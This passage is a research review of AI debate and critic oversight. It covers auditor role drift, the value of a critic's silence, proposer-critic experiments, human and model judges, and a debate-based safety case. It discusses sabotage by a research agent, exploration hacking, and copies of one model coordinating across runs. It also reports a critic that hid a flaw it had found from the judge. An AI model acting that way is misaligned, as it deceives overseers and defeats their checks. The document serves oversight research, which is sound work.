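Red-team agents often have longer conversations than critics do. Auditors using Petri, the testing tool described earlier, had up to 30 turns in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) and 60 in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). But research so far doesn't seem to have measured turn by turn whether automated auditors keep their role.

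The closest evidence comes from the simulated patients and students described earlier, which can drift from their descriptions over long conversations, though training reduces this. An auditor's task is harder because it has to play a user while secretly running a test, so it could remain convincing as the user but stop carrying out the test.

Auditors also have different roles. Under one set of instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor must observe passively and continue the scenario as the conversation implies. While the target works on its own, the auditor may send realistic automated notices but no new instructions. This auditor would leave its role by interfering, while one meant to apply pressure would do so by becoming too accommodating. A general hostility score would therefore misjudge at least one of them.

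The same instructions give the auditor a private space for thinking, hidden from the target, and tell it to use that space to check that it is following the instructions. In the echoing study, giving agents a private field for stating their role reduced echoing, but it is not known whether a private space also helps auditors.

The usual audit scores don't measure whether the auditor stays critical, because they rate the target's behaviour. A target may look well behaved because the auditor stopped testing it. Petri's rollback feature also makes it harder to follow an auditor's role through a single conversation. The researchers who allowed 30 turns switched this feature off, so each of their transcripts is one continuous conversation. A judge model could check each auditor message in such transcripts against the auditor's original instructions, then compare the early turns with the late ones.

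## What oversight loses when opposition weakens

When a critic doesn't object to an answer, an overseer has some reason to trust the answer. The strength of that reason depends on how often the critic would have objected to a wrong answer. If the critic gives way too easily, its silence is weaker evidence, even when the answer is right.

### What a critic's silence is worth

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers (32) and 10% of the right ones (6). That leaves 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones without an objection, so an answer without an objection is right 87.1% of the time (54/62).

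The authors then reply, and the critic withdraws half of its objections regardless of merit. This adds 3 right answers and 16 wrong ones to the group without objections, and only 70.4% of the answers in that group (57/81) are now right. The harm depends on which objections the critic drops. If it instead withdraws half of its mistaken objections and none of its sound ones, the figure is 87.7% (57/65), slightly higher than before the withdrawals.

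In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, h the share of wrong answers that still face an objection, and m the share of right answers that do. The chance that an answer without an objection is right is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − h)].

Withdrawing sound objections lowers h, and withdrawing mistaken ones lowers m. A good critic makes few mistaken objections, so withdrawing them helps little, while withdrawing sound ones can do much more harm. In the example, if the critic withdrew all 6 mistaken objections and just one sound one, its silence would be slightly less reliable than before (60/69, or 87.0%).

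An overseer who accepts every answer that draws no objection and rejects the rest can tolerate more. This overseer starts with 86 correct verdicts out of 100 and gains whenever more than half of the withdrawn objections were mistaken. Indiscriminate withdrawal reduces the total to 73, while withdrawing half of the mistaken objections and none of the valid ones raises it to 89.

After the critic drops half of its sound objections and half of its unsound ones, 16 of the remaining 19 are sound. That is 84%, the same share as before, so an overseer who checked only the remaining objections would not notice the loss.

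### When one objection is enough

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured how much a real critic helps a judge, using consultancy as the comparison condition. They tested five pairings of models. In each, one model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and then produce a new grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no private information.

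The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for accepting right answers and another for rejecting wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything scores poorly even if most answers are right. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published shares of critic verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Wrong answers the critic opposed | Right answers the critic opposed | Right when the critic agreed |
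|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 73% | 5% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78% | 1% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 49% | 3% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 47% | 4% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 63% | 16% | 81% |

Debate helped on three pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain on the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The gains came mostly from rejecting more wrong answers. The share of verdicts that accepted one fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed.

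Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and a judge that checks the critic's objection instead of merely summarising it. In the two pairings that showed no gain, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% with one.

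In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program would fail when its input was zero. The judge made a table that wrongly said the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. A more persistent critic might not have helped, because the judge already had the decisive objection and didn't check it.

The conditions are plausible but tentative. Both held on the same three pairings and failed on the same two, so the study can't show which matters more. The figures on checking come from reviews by Claude Opus, and nobody compared those reviews with human ones. A better judge also gains less from the critic. When the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its own debates, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

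Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the scores. On the three pairings that gained, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening stance agreed with judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts, at about a quarter to half the cost. On the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but the error rate barely changed.

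For tasks like these, a critic's persistence matters less when the aim is to judge a finished answer. The judge mainly needs the critic's first opinion, formed before the proposer can reply. Little is lost if the critic softens later, as long as that first opinion stays on the record. Keeping critics apart from authors also protects that first opinion.

The experiment's rules barred changes of position, so it did not test a critic that gives way. In one debate, that rule left the judge misinformed. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program accepted some totals too small for any tree. After recording its agreement, the critic worked out in its reasoning that the program would fail on such an input. It then cited an instruction to "always represent your position as correct" and told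 the judge that the solution was sound.

The judge rejected the program anyway. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic's argument with exposing the flaw, but in their published transcript the critic endorses the program throughout. A critic allowed to change its position could have reported the error.

### Training, long disputes and assigned sides

Rebuttals may still be useful in training despite these results. Elasky and colleagues scored verdicts on answers that were already written, whereas a proposer in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats the proposer's accuracy after training as the measure that matters, not necessarily the judge's.

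The Google DeepMind experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggest that the critic has to keep changing along with the proposer. Preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training with a judge alone, and neither did runs that allowed draws. Rebuttals brought no advantage with the standard judge, but with a deliberately weakened judge they raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttals.

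The proposer-critic format also puts little pressure on the critic to oppose. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the proposer-critic work, the researchers agreed that their form of debate isn't adversarial. They said they wanted to test zero-sum versions while optimising the debaters.

Long disputes are different again. A critic can often expose a faulty program in one message by naming an input on which it fails. In the prime-counting dispute from the 2018 proposal, the opponent had to identify a false count about twenty times in a row. If it does so with probability s at each step, it completes the dispute with probability

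s²⁰.

An opponent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 82% of 20-step disputes, while one that is 95% reliable finishes only 36%. A small tendency to give way would barely affect a single review but would ruin a debate of this length.

A debater assigned to oppose an answer will object whether the answer is right or wrong. Its objection, which was the main signal in the proposer-critic study, is therefore no evidence of an error. Oversight has to rely on the debater's arguments instead, so any weakening of them is a direct loss.

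### Human and model judges

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did assign sides to its debaters. Each debater gave three speeches of up to 100 words, and judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The study balanced its groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

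Human judges became more accurate with debate but not with consultancy. The improvement within the debate group is unlikely to be due to chance. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain because the groups were small, with about 92 judges in one and 80 in the other, based on the published percentages. Even after a debate, only 57.6% of judges were right, so the debater arguing for the false statement won more than 40% of the time.

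Of the human judges who read a debate on the statement they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining several people's separate votes helped, especially when more confident votes counted for more, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy.

An opponent that argues to the end can't help a judge that doesn't use its arguments, and results varied among model judges. GPT-5.2 improved, while the accuracy of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better models had little room to improve, since they probably knew many of the facts from training. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic but to revise it if given strong reasons. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%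 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%.

Opposition can also weaken among the judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time during discussion and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and gave them different personal backgrounds, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Designers who preserve disagreement between debaters can therefore still lose it among the judges if copies of one model decide the verdict together.

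The study doesn't show what happens when the debaters converge, because one of its rules was meant to prevent that. The researchers ran no debates without the rule, so the rule's effect on the judges is unknown.

### Agreement on the same false answer

A critic can fail before any conversation begins, by making the same mistake as the proposer. In the worked example, the critic raised no objection to 8 wrong answers, so greater persistence would not have helped with those. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, between 9% and 26% of the answers that critics agreed with were wrong. Where reviewers examined these cases, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only against that framing in at least 85% of them.

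In a pilot debate on competition mathematics, the problem asked how many candies were needed in a class of 25 students, and the proposer answered 300. The critic called the derivation sound and said that an exhaustive check confirmed the maximum. The official answer is different, and neither agent had questioned the proposer's reading of the problem.

Agents' correct answers are sometimes marked wrong because the answer key is faulty. In earlier debates on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw a single answer without arguments. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review found problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates and said to include both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, both agents would have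 returned ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. The earlier finding that judges rarely catch shared errors after a coding debate is therefore weaker than it looked.

Training can break up a false agreement. In one condition of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer had instructions to give a wrong answer, and the critic had instructions to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending the proposer's errors. Early in training, the critic often missed blatant mistakes or conceded to flawed mathematics. As training went on, the proposer ignored its instructions and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy roughly matched that of runs with ordinary instructions, but the judge's verdicts were less accurate because the critic kept inventing errors.

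This result is encouraging but limited. The proposer could find the right answers all along and was only following a prompt, so the researchers call this a mild test. A mistake that both agents make without being prompted to would be harder to train away, because neither would already have a correct alternative.

### Which parts of the debate safety case depend on opposition

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company would train the agent through debate to make it honest, which they define as giving correct answers. Their argument has four main claims:

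1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with another strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't yet make this a strong argument. Both debaters are honest in the intended equilibrium and should often agree, so agreement between them doesn't undermine the argument by itself.

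The first claim fails if a debater lets a false answer stand when an objection would have won. Rare lapses of this kind may be hard to detect. If a debater stays silent in 2% of all debates and could have won each of those by objecting, then objecting would raise its win rate by only 2 points, which ordinary variation in training might hide. Debaters might also avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, a problem called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable safeguard against this a major gap.

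One suggested safeguard is to freeze the proposer and keep training its opponent. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer was probably already playing well. But an opponent that also held back would produce the same result, so the test works only if the opponent tries to win.

A plateau in training is weak evidence of equilibrium, as the Google DeepMind runs show. Comparisons between earlier and later versions suggest that the critic stopped improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%. Yet the model succeeded at classifying solutions when rewarded for it directly, which suggests that debate training left some of its ability unused.

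The second claim rests partly on comparing debate with a process too large to carry out. It would involve writing out every possible argument and counterargument and having human judges, or a model that simulates them, assess every branch. A real debate follows only one branch, so if the debaters converge too early, they may never reach the branch that contains the flaw. In that case, the full process would still find the flaw, and the assumption that a debate reaches the same result would fail.

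When both sides settle on the same false answer, the claim that fails depends on why nobody objects:

- If an objection would win, the debaters haven't reached equilibrium, and the first claim fails.
- If the judge shares the mistake, an honest objector would lose. The false agreement is then an equilibrium, and the second claim fails.
- If neither debater can find the flaw with the computing power available, neither has a better strategy to switch to. The second claim fails again, because the full process would have exposed the flaw.

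A mistaken judge is an especially awkward problem because more training would strengthen the false agreement. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out over training, but not their systematic ones. They consider good human input one of the hardest requirements to meet, and the October 2026 results for human judges support that view.

Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to handle flaws that neither side can find. One agent breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability. The second agent doesn't need to locate the flaw as long as it is suitably unsure about the claims. That protection is lost if the second agent shares the first's mistake and gives the false claim a high probability.

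Other parts of the second claim depend less on opposition. For example, the protocol requires its conclusions to stay the same when the probabilities change slightly. If they don't, it gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

The third claim is vulnerable because the company would also use debate to correct the agent during deployment. If the debaters stop opposing each other, the training signal meant to correct the agent weakens. Disagreement resolution has a similar weakness, because the exchange ends once the participants agree.

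Buhl and colleagues add a stricter check for finished research papers, which must pass n separate debates. Suppose that both debaters share the mistake in a fraction b of false papers and never catch those, and that each debate catches any other false paper with probability c. The share of false papers that pass is then

b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ⁿ.

Suppose each debate has a 50% chance (c = 0.5) of catching a false paper's mistake, unless the debaters share that mistake. After ten debates, about 0.1% of false papers pass if the debaters share no mistakes. If they share the mistake in 5% of false papers, 5.1% pass, and more debates can't reduce that below 5%.

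The fourth claim depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose a research run involves 1,000 actions and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. If the error rate is 1% and errors are independent, a run contains about 10 bad actions and practically never reaches 50. But if a shared mistake spoils half the actions in one run out of 50 and the other runs are flawless, the average error rate is still 1%, and the spoiled run contains 500 bad actions.

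Buhl and colleagues would reset the agent and its datacentre after each run to stop errors from building up. They acknowledge that copies of one system might still coordinate across runs. Even without coordination, each new copy can repeat a mistake built into the model.
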